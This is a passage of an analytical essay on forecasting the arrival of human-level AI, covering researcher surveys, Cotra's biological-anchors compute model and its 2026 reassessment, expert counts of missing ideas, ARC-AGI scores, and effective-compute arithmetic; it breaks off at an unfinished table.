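AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to each respondent's answer, adjusted for the year of the question, and got a median date of 2392, which is 372 years after 2020. A 5% answer from 2012 gives exactly this result, because 5% progress in 20 years implies a total of 400 years. Of those, 20 had passed when Hanson asked and another 8 had passed by 2020.

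AI Impacts had also asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. It asked how long they had worked in their area and how far the area had advanced since they started, as a fraction of the distance that then remained to human-level performance. It used 107 of 111 responses, leaving out areas that respondents placed at or beyond human level. The median was 36 years from 2020, or 2056.

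Both extrapolations assume that progress continues at the average rate respondents have observed, although 67% of those in the 2016 survey thought progress in their area was accelerating. They also assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If human-level AI must do essentially all cognitive work, that date is too early, because half the subfields would still be below human level. Human-level AI would then arrive only when the slowest necessary subfield reaches human level, and that subfield might not exist yet.

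Experience explains much of the gap between 36 and 372 years. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, while AI Impacts accepted everyone. When it split the 2016 answers by experience, the medians were far apart:

| Time in the field | Responses | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

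Part of this gap can arise even when researchers agree about history. In the earlier example, where research doubles its speed every decade, someone with twenty years of experience has seen average progress of 0.25% a year and extrapolates to 380 years. A colleague who arrived ten years ago has seen 0.33% a year and gets 285. The real gap is much larger, about sixfold, so newcomers may also overrate recent advances, as AI Impacts suggests. The 2016 survey also missed areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, whose experts had given Hanson low figures. Deep learning had also achieved less when Hanson collected most of his answers, before 2016.

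Other results from the 2016 survey are odd. Answers from respondents who named all of machine learning as their area implied 32 years, while answers from those who named a narrow area implied 44. The whole field should take at least as long to reach human level as any of its parts, so the order looks backwards. The groups' reported sizes, 69 and 70, also add up to more than the 107 responses in the calculation. When AI Impacts asked directly for the year with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, the median answer was also 36 years from 2020. The match may only mean that people used the same intuition for both questions, and AI Impacts notes that other wordings gave less consistent answers.

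Recent language models are evidence against the assumption of constant speed, at least in language. Cardie's 20% in twenty years is 1% a year, which would put natural language processing at about 33% in 2026. Kautz's figure would put it at 15%. By late 2026, language models could translate, summarise, answer questions and prove new theorems, though they still misread some requests. Neither percentage fits that record if the field is defined as it was in the 1990s. Epoch AI (2026) also finds that progress on leading benchmarks is accelerating, and attributes this partly to reasoning models.

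This is strong evidence against 2392, but it doesn't show that the original fractions were wrong. Language research may have covered only 10–20% of the distance by the mid-2010s and then sped up. The 2056 date is closer to current forecasts, and the inexperienced group's median of 2044 is closer still. That group may have done well because its members had seen only the recent, faster period, which happened to be the better guide to later progress. Robotics could still end up closer to the pessimistic answers, since progress in text is weak evidence of progress in grasping.

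### A total measured in compute

A forecaster can define the total as an amount of compute instead of asking for percentages. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. A model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact, so it isn't quite the same as human-level AI.

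Her main estimates come from the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the arithmetic the model does per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra estimates F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K and α, which come from theory and from experiments on existing networks, convert P into the number of training examples. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. One word may be enough for predicting the next word, while judging a business strategy might take months or years.

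The horizon is her largest source of uncertainty. Take a horizon of 3 × 10^4 seconds, a little over eight hours, and about 10^14 training examples. The requirement is then

10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP,

roughly 10^11 times what GPT-3 used. With a horizon a thousand times longer, everything else being equal, the total would be a thousand times larger.

Cotra spread her probability over six such anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low. The table gives her weights. The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI, which swaps her weights for the short and long horizons.

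| Anchor | Basis of the total | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
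| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The totals at both ends depend heavily on judgment. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years. Cotra's median estimate for the lifetime total is roughly ten thousand times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. At the high end, she estimates that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second, or about 10^41 FLOP over a billion years.

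She also used the absence of transformative AI as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. So she ruled out totals below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution. The same argument applies whenever someone trains a larger model that isn't transformative.

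To get a date, Cotra projected when developers could afford these totals. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

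Hanson's formula can be applied to a compute total, but it makes sense to measure progress in orders of magnitude, because compute had been growing by a roughly constant factor each year. In 2022, Epoch AI put Google's PaLM language model at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and said that training compute had grown ten-billionfold since 2010. If the total needed is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, researchers had covered ten orders of magnitude since 2010 and had ten to go. That makes f 50% and t 12 years, so the formula gives 12 more years and a date of 2034. Measured in FLOP instead, PaLM had reached less than a ten-billionth of the total, and the formula gives about 140 billion more years. Hanson's respondents named no unit, so a reader can't tell whether their 5% was closer to a fraction of the orders of magnitude or a fraction of the total FLOP.

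### The 2026 reassessment of biological anchors

The main reassessment is *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) by the blogger Scott Alexander. He credits Cotra with predicting that AI would keep improving as compute grew, and with choosing anchors that still look reasonable. But he thinks her date was about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She forecast that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Later data from Epoch AI give about 200%, so each year the same result takes a third of the compute.

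Her rate came mostly from one paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until they matched AlexNet. The best one needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate further. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but nobody could yet aim at a transformative task, which might also require progress on several separate problems. She said she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Alexander replies that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to improve, while frontier tasks had far more room. Measured gains always depend on the comparison used, and this comparison made the forecast too slow.

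A simplified version of the model shows how much each mistake affected the result. The medium-horizon total is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 11/log10(g) years. Cotra's long-run assumptions about prices and spending imply that physical compute grows 1.87-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the data Alexander uses.

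| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.4× | 29 | 2049 |
| Algorithms at the unadjusted AlexNet rate | 3.1× | 22 | 2042 |
| Only algorithms corrected, to 3× a year | 5.6× | 15 | 2035 |
| Only physical compute corrected, to 3.6× a year | 4.7× | 16 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11 | 2031 |

The first date is close to Cotra's 2052, and the last is close to the 2030 that Alexander reports from John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into a later model of the same type. (Alexander also says that the old models expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but this is probably a slip, since 3.6 is his figure for physical compute alone and Cotra's assumptions multiply to about 2.4.) In this version, the correction to physical compute matters almost as much as the one to algorithms. The table overstates Cotra's mistake about physical compute,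 because it leaves out the rapid growth in spending that she expected until 2025.

The denominator affects the date less than one might expect. A total ten times larger delays the date by about 2.6 years at Cotra's rate and about one year at the corrected rate. This is why the wide disagreement among the anchors doesn't trouble Alexander. He adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This is weak evidence for the method, though, because an analyst can add equally implausible extremes to both ends of any estimate without moving its middle. Alexander accepts that the cancellation may have been luck.

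Critics had identified some of the weak points in advance. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing that a long and complicated report depended on very few numbers, one of them the barely researched rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster, and objected that Cotra had used single values for uncertain quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole approach because he expected a paradigm change that no measure of efficiency could capture. Alexander thinks no such change has happened. He considers the shift to reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, too small to matter over so many orders of magnitude. Still, a total in training FLOP leaves out that extra compute, which is a gap in the method.

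The verdict that Cotra's forecast was twenty years too late is also provisional. Human-level AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so the verdict rests on comparing her forecast with other forecasts. It treats transformative AI and human-level AI as interchangeable, but a system might match skilled people at cognitive work years before it transforms the economy, in which case her date would be less wrong than it looks.

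The corrected rate is also disputed. Three estimates that Byrnes collects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* give halving times of 6 to 8 months, or a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from training after pretraining. If that rate had applied since 2020, the table's calculation would put transformative AI at about 2025 or 2026. Since it didn't arrive, either the rate can't be extended over the whole period, or it measures something other than progress toward the total, or the total is too low.

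### Point estimate or upper limit

Some defenders say biological anchors are meant to bound when human-level AI will arrive, not to pick a year. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The forum post *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* sets out two assumptions behind the upper bound, that compute is the main bottleneck and that AI companies are not much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence. If both hold, human-level AI arrives by the time companies have as much compute as nature used, and possibly earlier.

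On this reading, an early arrival wouldn't count against the anchors. The limit is also very loose. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that evolution's 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods. She pointed out that AlphaStar's training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet produced a system far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. But an upper limit on compute gives an upper limit on the date only if compute keeps growing until it reaches the total. And if human-level AI depends on an enabling idea that nobody has found, compute isn't the bottleneck and there is no upper limit.

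Yudkowsky renewed his criticism in December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy had treated Cotra's median of about 30 years as its working view, that the reasoning behind it was invalid, and that it had influenced funding. One researcher replied that biological anchors were a poor way to predict timelines but better than the alternatives. He agreed that the original dates were too late but, unlike Alexander, thinks the main mistake was leaving out the help that AI systems would give to AI research before they became transformative. Alexander doubts this because such help had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026.

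In a later comment in Yudkowsky's thread, the same researcher said he worried most about the assumption that the gap in efficiency between natural and artificial things is about the same in different domains. If it is, comparing wings with aircraft or eyes with cameras would indicate how far a neural network should fall short of a brain. The support for this assumption came from one eight-page document, and he would want more comparisons, from more periods, before relying on it heavily. Another participant had already objected that a weak argument shouldn't move anyone's forecast much, even if it is the best available. I find the objection persuasive for the exact median, but less so for the broad claim that, as of 2020, human-level AI within a few decades was a serious possibility.

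### Tests for a usable denominator

A forecaster should fix the total before counting progress toward it. Otherwise the goal can seem further away after a disappointing decade and closer after a good one. Hanson partly guarded against this by holding respondents to the old definitions of their fields, though they still judged the distance after the progress had happened. Cotra published her totals and growth rates in 2020, so Alexander could check each one six years later and find which rate was wrong. Nobody can check a percentage this way if a user guessed it after reading a list of past ideas.

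Progress and the total must also be measured in the same unit. This is hard for ideas, because nothing in nature shows how many components of a given size human-level AI requires. It is easier for compute, because both can be measured in FLOP. But algorithmic improvements must first be converted into FLOP, and Cotra's conversion relied on image classifiers. The forecaster must also count each improvement only once, either by adding it to effective compute or by lowering the amount of compute required.

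The last check is to change the starting date or the target and see how much the answer changes. With a compute total, the starting date affects the estimated growth rate, but the gap remaining in 2022 is ten orders of magnitude whether the count begins in 2010 or 1950. Replacing the medium horizon with the long one adds about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or between two and seven years at the growth rates above. The survey method is much less stable, since choosing explanation instead of natural language to represent AI changes the answer from 80 years to more than 3,980.

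## Counting the ideas still missing

A forecaster can also list the abilities that people have and AI systems lack, then estimate how many research ideas each one needs. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, proposes a survey version of this, which would ask people about each missing ability, such as continual learning or hierarchical planning, instead of asking when AGI will arrive. Bouchard guesses that most people would then give later dates for AGI.

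Researchers who publish counts usually list several missing abilities and estimate that a small number of ideas are still needed, but they rarely say which idea would supply which ability. They also differ a lot in how large an advance they count as one idea.

| Researcher | Date | Ideas missing | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Carmack, games programmer and founder of Keen Technologies | 2023 | about six | an "insight", with no size given |
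| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | no number | a fundamental principle of machine learning |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | probably one or two | about as large as the transformer |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | none named | – |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | February 2026 | several | close to a new paradigm |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | September 2026 | no number | an alternative to language models |

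### What the experts have in mind

Hassabis gives the longest list of gaps. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably take "one or two more big breakthroughs". He had in mind continual learning (learning that continues after a model's release), better memory, long-term planning, and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can consult while it answers. He would like models to keep only what is important in that window, as the brain does. He also considers world models essential because they would let a system plan years ahead, as people do when they study for a degree to get a better job.

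By April 2026 Hassabis seemed less sure that any breakthrough was necessary. He put the chance at about half in an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, which appeared in Korean as *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*. Glasp's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory are unsolved and necessary. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks refining existing methods has an even chance of supplying all these abilities.

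The breakthroughs Hassabis describes are larger than modest ideas. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of another interview, describes them as "transformer-level". The original transformer had about six main parts, so two such breakthroughs could amount to a dozen ideas if each part counts as one.

He also sets a high standard for AGI. A system would have to be able to invent something like general relativity or a new genre of art, and control a body as well as an athlete does. Solving Erdős problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, doesn't impress him much, because a person had to think of them. A system that only has to do cognitive work about as well as skilled people may therefore not need all the ideas he considers missing.

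His list has also changed. According to Bouchard, it included reasoning in general in January 2025. A year later, he asked only for better long-term reasoning.

Sutskever's more specific complaint, made to the podcaster Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He likens current models to the first, because companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

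In the same interview he describes a smaller idea, the value function. When companies train a model to reason, it may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until a grader marks the result. A value function estimates how well the model is doing along the way. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. Similarly, a model that abandons an approach after a thousand steps could immediately learn not to try it again. But Sutskever thinks a model without a value function can learn the same things, only more slowly. If he's right, extra hardware could replace the value function, and a forecaster shouldn't count it as a necessary idea.

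Sutskever doesn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep improving models, but that something important will still be missing. Calcalist describes this as a fundamental principle that would make models more productive. Sutskever may once have thought differently. When he was OpenAI's chief scientist, Dwarkesh Podcast titled part of an interview with him "New ideas are overrated", though the heading may exaggerate what he said.

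Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, thinks AGI is several major breakthroughs away. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a podcast summary, his main technical reason is that since 2012 researchers have almost exclusively trained circuits, which are far less expressive than programs. A circuit that adds two ten-digit numbers has a fixed number of parts and can't handle an eleventh digit, while a program of a few lines can loop over numbers of any length. This does limit a single pass through a neural network, but the objection is weaker for reasoning models, which run the same network again for every token they write and can reread their earlier steps. They can also write and run programs. Russell still rejects the view that scaling up reasoning models will be enough.

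He also said that the industry had hit diminishing returns, according to Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. But he spoke in February 2026, the same month that log-perplexity began to fall much faster, according to METR's analysis.

Carmack's estimate is the oldest. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* reported in 2023 that he believed AGI was half a dozen insights away and gave his effort a 60% chance of initial success by 2030. He started with $20 million and a handful of staff, working from his house, so he presumably meant insights that a few people could find and test on modest hardware. In a talk, Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he described a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He built it because he thinks researchers rely too much on simulated games that wait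 for the program to move. He was still working on fundamental problems then, and it is unclear how many of the insights, if any, he thought anyone had found.

In September 2026 LeCun still rejected language models as a path to human-level AI, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Hassabis, who disagrees, is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI, and thinks the only open question is whether they will be all of it. If LeCun is right, some past ideas belong to a line of research that ends before human level, so a forecaster can't simply add the missing ideas to the ones already found.

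### Those who name no missing idea

At the other extreme, some company leaders talk as if present methods will be enough. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as saying that everything visible today suggests AGI will happen. It also quotes Amodei as saying that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement will expect AGI by 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 he still expected it within one or two years, according to Stellar Moments.

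Neither man quite says that no ideas are missing. Past improvement includes the effect of every idea researchers found, so someone who extrapolates it assumes that ideas will keep arriving at a similar rate. The same blog post points out that reasoning models and tool use both came after GPT-4, so a forecaster who had declared the methods complete when GPT-4 appeared would have missed both.

Altman also named a gap at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he said that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously. Steve Newman, who wrote the essay, had never heard him mention that gap before. John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, says it is hard to know what AI needs.

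### From gaps to ideas

Several items on Hassabis's list might come down to the problem of learning from few examples, so one idea could close several gaps. Companies train current models on tens of trillions of tokens, far more than anyone comes across while working on a project. A model that could learn from a handful of examples could learn on the job. It could remember which approaches had failed, keep track of a long project and adapt to a particular user. Newman describes keeping track of a project as a kind of continuous learning from few examples.

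The same idea would make long tasks easier to train. If a grader marks each attempt only as a success or failure, the model gets roughly one bit of information per attempt. That is bearable when an attempt takes a few minutes, but on month-long projects the model would get only about one bit a month.

In other cases, closing one gap may take several ideas. A model that learns continuously has to update its parameters without losing what it already knows, and choose which experiences to keep. A company would also want to combine what thousands of copies had learned. Newman doubts that this will be simple, because a copy that worked as an accountant and one that worked as a therapist will have changed in different ways. The accountant copy will also have learned private details about its clients, which the company must keep out of the combined model. Hassabis points out that AlphaZero and its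 relatives already learned from experience in board games. No one knows yet whether their techniques will work in the real world.

Even the ability to learn from few examples may not be a single ability. People use it to learn to drive, work out the rule behind a puzzle, settle into a new job and spot the trick in a mathematics problem. Nobody knows the answer to Newman's question of whether these are the same skill.

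If a forecast treats the gaps separately, as the survey Bouchard proposes would, the chance of closing them all still depends on how they are linked. Suppose each of five gaps has an 80% chance of closing by a certain year. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all five close is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If one idea would close them all, the chance is 80%.

A list of missing ideas can also include an ability that is only a result of the missing idea. People can picture a room from an angle they have never seen, so an engineer might add a separate module that builds three-dimensional scenes. But if this ability comes from some more general way of learning, the module will copy one result of that learning, and the system will still lack the others.

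Some missing ideas become apparent only after others are found. In the 1980s and 1990s, Newman went to an annual computer graphics conference, where the new films always looked realistic to him. A year later he would laugh at the same characters because someone had worked out how to simulate hair. AI may be similar, in which case today's lists of missing ideas are incomplete by an unknown amount.

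### How efficiently people learn

Comparing AI with animals is one way to check expert opinion, because whatever a brain does is physically possible. The machine learning researcher John Langford makes this argument in *Headroom for AI development*, written with help from Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb, and compares current models with animals in three respects.

Langford's main comparison is between language models and children. A person who reads 300 words a minute takes in about 6.5 tokens a second, and speech runs at about half that rate. Sleep and many other activities involve no language, so he estimates an average of one token a second. At that rate, a person takes 31 years to encounter a billion tokens. GPT-4 is rumoured to have learned from about ten thousand times as many.

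The second comparison is with the Portia spider, which can spend up to an hour following a route it has planned to its prey, with a brain a million times smaller than a person's. Langford estimates that a model could store the connections of such a brain in 100 million numbers and run on a chip that performs a billion operations a second. He isn't sure that any existing model, of any size, can do as well in the real world.

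The third is memory. A squirrel returns to nuts it buried months earlier, and a model would need billions of visual tokens in its context window to hold everything the squirrel saw in between. The task is probably easier than this makes it sound, because the squirrel only has to remember where the nuts are and can forget nearly everything else. Hassabis wants this kind of selective memory.

Langford also considers possible explanations for the language gap. People see and hear as well as read. If a picture is worth a thousand words, their total rises a thousandfold, to about a trillion tokens by age 31, and a tenfold gap remains. Better training text hasn't closed the gap either. Microsoft's Phi models learned from carefully chosen data, but the latest still used ten trillion tokens and is generally weaker than GPT-4.

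The number of ideas needed to close the gap depends on how much data a forecaster assumes each idea saves. If each idea halves the data a model needs, a ten-thousandfold gap takes about 13 ideas and a tenfold gap takes between three and four. If each idea cuts the data by a factor of ten, the counts are four and one. This range of one to 13 is based on the assumption that a system must learn as efficiently as a child. Often it doesn't have to, because developers can collect more data. Langford replies that in some areas they can't, such as robot demonstrations or translation of a new language.

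The comparison is good evidence that better learning methods exist, but much weaker evidence of how many ideas separate them from current ones, since a single unfamiliar learning rule could account for most of the difference.

### The information in the genome

Newman uses DNA to estimate how far AI is from human level. The human genome contains a few billion bits of information, so he treats a person as the product of billions of design decisions, most of them heavily optimised by evolution. After setting aside junk DNA and the decisions that shape the rest of the body, he guesses that hundreds of millions shape the brain. He doubts that language models embody nearly that many, and concludes that their designs are very crude.

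Counting every design decision as an idea would overstate how much AI research remains, because each decision is only one bit and an idea takes many. Suppose it takes a page of code, or 2,000 characters, to write down a modest idea. At eight bits per character, that is 16,000 bits. If the brain reflects 300 million bits of design, it contains the equivalent of about 19,000 ideas.

Langford's figures give a much smaller total for language. Humans and chimpanzees differ by about 35 million base pairs, the units of DNA, each of which carries two bits. If the lineages separated ten million years ago and language arose within the last million years, about a tenth of the differences date from the period of language. Half of those are on the human side, which leaves 1.75 million base pairs, or 3.5 million bits, about 220 pages of code. He calls this a crude upper bound. It doesn't help to count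 the missing ideas, because current AI plainly isn't at roughly the stage our ancestors were at before language.

Langford instead uses the figures to argue against the idea that children learn language quickly because they inherit most of it. The information they inherit is at least a hundred times smaller than a modern language model, so they can't inherit anything like a trained model. They could still inherit a very good learning method, since a short program can greatly reduce how much data a learner needs.

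Even 220 may be far too many. Much of the genome's information solves problems that engineers don't have. To get from a rat's brain to a person's, evolution had to supply more blood and guard against brain cancer, while a developer who wants a larger network changes a number and buys more chips. Training can also replace design. Evolution had to fit whatever a newborn needs into the genome, but GPT-4's developers let training data determine the values of its reported 1.8 trillion parameters. Although nature used a lot of information to build a brain, researchers may not need as much.

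### A simple core

Steven Byrnes, whose estimates of algorithmic progress appeared earlier, holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple core, located mainly in the cortex, that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. If he is right, the number of missing ideas may be close to one, but that idea would be a new paradigm.

Part of his case is that eight billion people share essentially one brain design and can do many different things with it. Any of them who wants to do industrial design, for example, can learn it. Researchers already know about many of the brain's other methods, such as feedback loops and learning from rewards, and use them where they help. So he doubts that the remaining progress will come from copying more of the brain's parts into language models one at a time. He expects that once a system based on the core does something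 impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence may take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that a simple core can still take years to find and develop. Modern language models arguably have a simple core too. A guide of about 30 pages could explain most of what matters about them, but getting from the first versions to current ones took many years of research. He expects early versions of a new paradigm to be weak. To match top experts, they might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, and researchers would then have to work through a long series of improvements. Developers could also combine a weak early version with language models, which would make progress look more gradual.

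Another participant in the debate argued that natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain must consist of many innovations that helped on their own. Byrnes accepts this, but thinks the early steps would only do what language models can already do, so nobody would be impressed until the last ones were in place. Similarly, inventors improved the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that works until the final part is in.

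Greenblatt's reply seems right about the count, because the transformer is a close precedent. Its core idea fits on a page, but most of its original parts have since changed. A forecaster who predicted in 2016 that one idea was missing would have been right about the paradigm but missed nearly all of the modest ideas that followed. Byrnes's view of what is missing is harder to dismiss, because profitable ideas do sometimes go unnoticed for decades. His example is putting wheels on suitcases.

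### The record of ARC-AGI

Few claims that AI needs a new idea have been specific enough to check. One of the best is about ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory.

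In 2024 Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, offered more than $1 million for a solution scoring above 85%. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* quotes him: "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." He thought that a transformer could in principle represent long chains of exact reasoning, but that it lacked the right learning algorithm. The most effective programs at the time searched automatically through possible architectures. He expected the winning idea to come from an outsider.

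Language models then improved very quickly. In December 2024 ARC Prize announced that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had far surpassed GPT-4o, which scored about 5%. The organisation has since released ARC-AGI-2, a version of the test with harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, a version made up of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve.

| Version | Date of result | Model | Score |
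|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, cheaper setting | 75.7% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3, with 172 times the compute | 87.5% |
| 1 | early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| 2 | early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
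| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The results for the third version come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5*, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, all from 2026.

On the first version, a new method probably mattered more than scale. Switching from GPT-4o to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the score by about 70 points, while using 172 times more compute added another 12. These gains don't cleanly separate method from scale, because even in its cheaper setting o3 used much more compute per puzzle than GPT-4o, and it had trained on public practice puzzles. Later models also did better for very little money. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives a cost of $0.52 per puzzle for the 98% score.

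So Knoop was right that larger versions of the 2024 models wouldn't have been enough, at least at any reasonable cost. He was less right about where the missing idea would come from and how unfamiliar it would be, since large companies found it and applied it to language models instead of replacing them. Some researchers would call reasoning models a breakthrough, though Alexander thinks the change was small.

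The gains on the third version are harder to explain. The best score on the standard software rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or only about 1.9-fold in six months, so hardware alone probably doesn't explain the rise unless the models were already close to some threshold. Software clearly helped, since the same model gained 37 points without extra training when it ran on the same day with OpenAI's tools for managing its context. Hassabis lists the use of context as one of the gaps, and a fairly modest piece of engineering seems to have closed much of it, at least for these games.

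Training data may explain some of the rest. Sutskever suspects that companies let well-known tests influence their choice of practice tasks, often without intending to. A model trained on thousands of small games will do better on ARC-AGI-3 whether or not it has become better at learning in general.

A list of gaps can count several missing abilities as one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are the clearest example. In 2024, picking up an unfamiliar task looked like a single missing ability. The first and third versions of the puzzle test are both supposed to measure it, but in early 2026 the model could solve almost every puzzle in the first and almost none in the third.

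An older test had a similar history. In 1972 Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, argued that a computer couldn't tell what a pronoun refers to in certain ambiguous sentences without understanding the world. Hector Levesque turned such sentences into a formal test in 2012, and by 2019 a language model called BERT scored about 90%. BERT used a new idea, the transformer, which Google researchers had invented in the meantime to improve translation. Someone counting the ideas needed to solve Winograd's sentences probably wouldn't have included the transformer.

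## Expressing an idea as a multiple of compute

A long list of missing ideas matters less if developers can make up for each one with more hardware. The argument that they can starts from ideas like ReLU and soft attention. If each one only lets a model do the same thing with less compute, it is worth some multiple of compute, and the multiples combine:

E = C × m1 × m2 × m3 × …

C is physical compute, each m is the multiple for one idea, and E is effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also defines effective compute as the efficiency gain times the training compute. Suppose a developer has 10^25 FLOP and three ideas worth 1.5×, 2× and 3×. Effective compute is then 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival with only the first two ideas can match this by using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If performance depends only on E, more physical compute can make up for a missing idea, so lacking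 the idea can only delay progress.

An idea can be expressed as a multiple of compute only if it is worth the same multiple at every scale. Byrnes quotes an example from Amodei in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. With a 2× idea, a model that scores 40% on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and one that scores 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million.

It isn't clear who first made this argument. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trace the assumption that gains multiply to work by Davidson and colleagues in 2023 and Ho and colleagues in 2024. But in her 2020 forecast, Cotra had already multiplied algorithmic gains by growth in hardware, and in late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared ideas with multiples of compute in a debate with Yudkowsky.

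### The exchange rate

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the higher rate, one year of growth equals about 2.3 ideas of 2× each (log(5)/log(2)). The number of ideas is very different for ideas of other sizes.

| Size of each idea | Ideas that a year of 5× growth can replace | Time to replace ten ideas |
|---|---|---|
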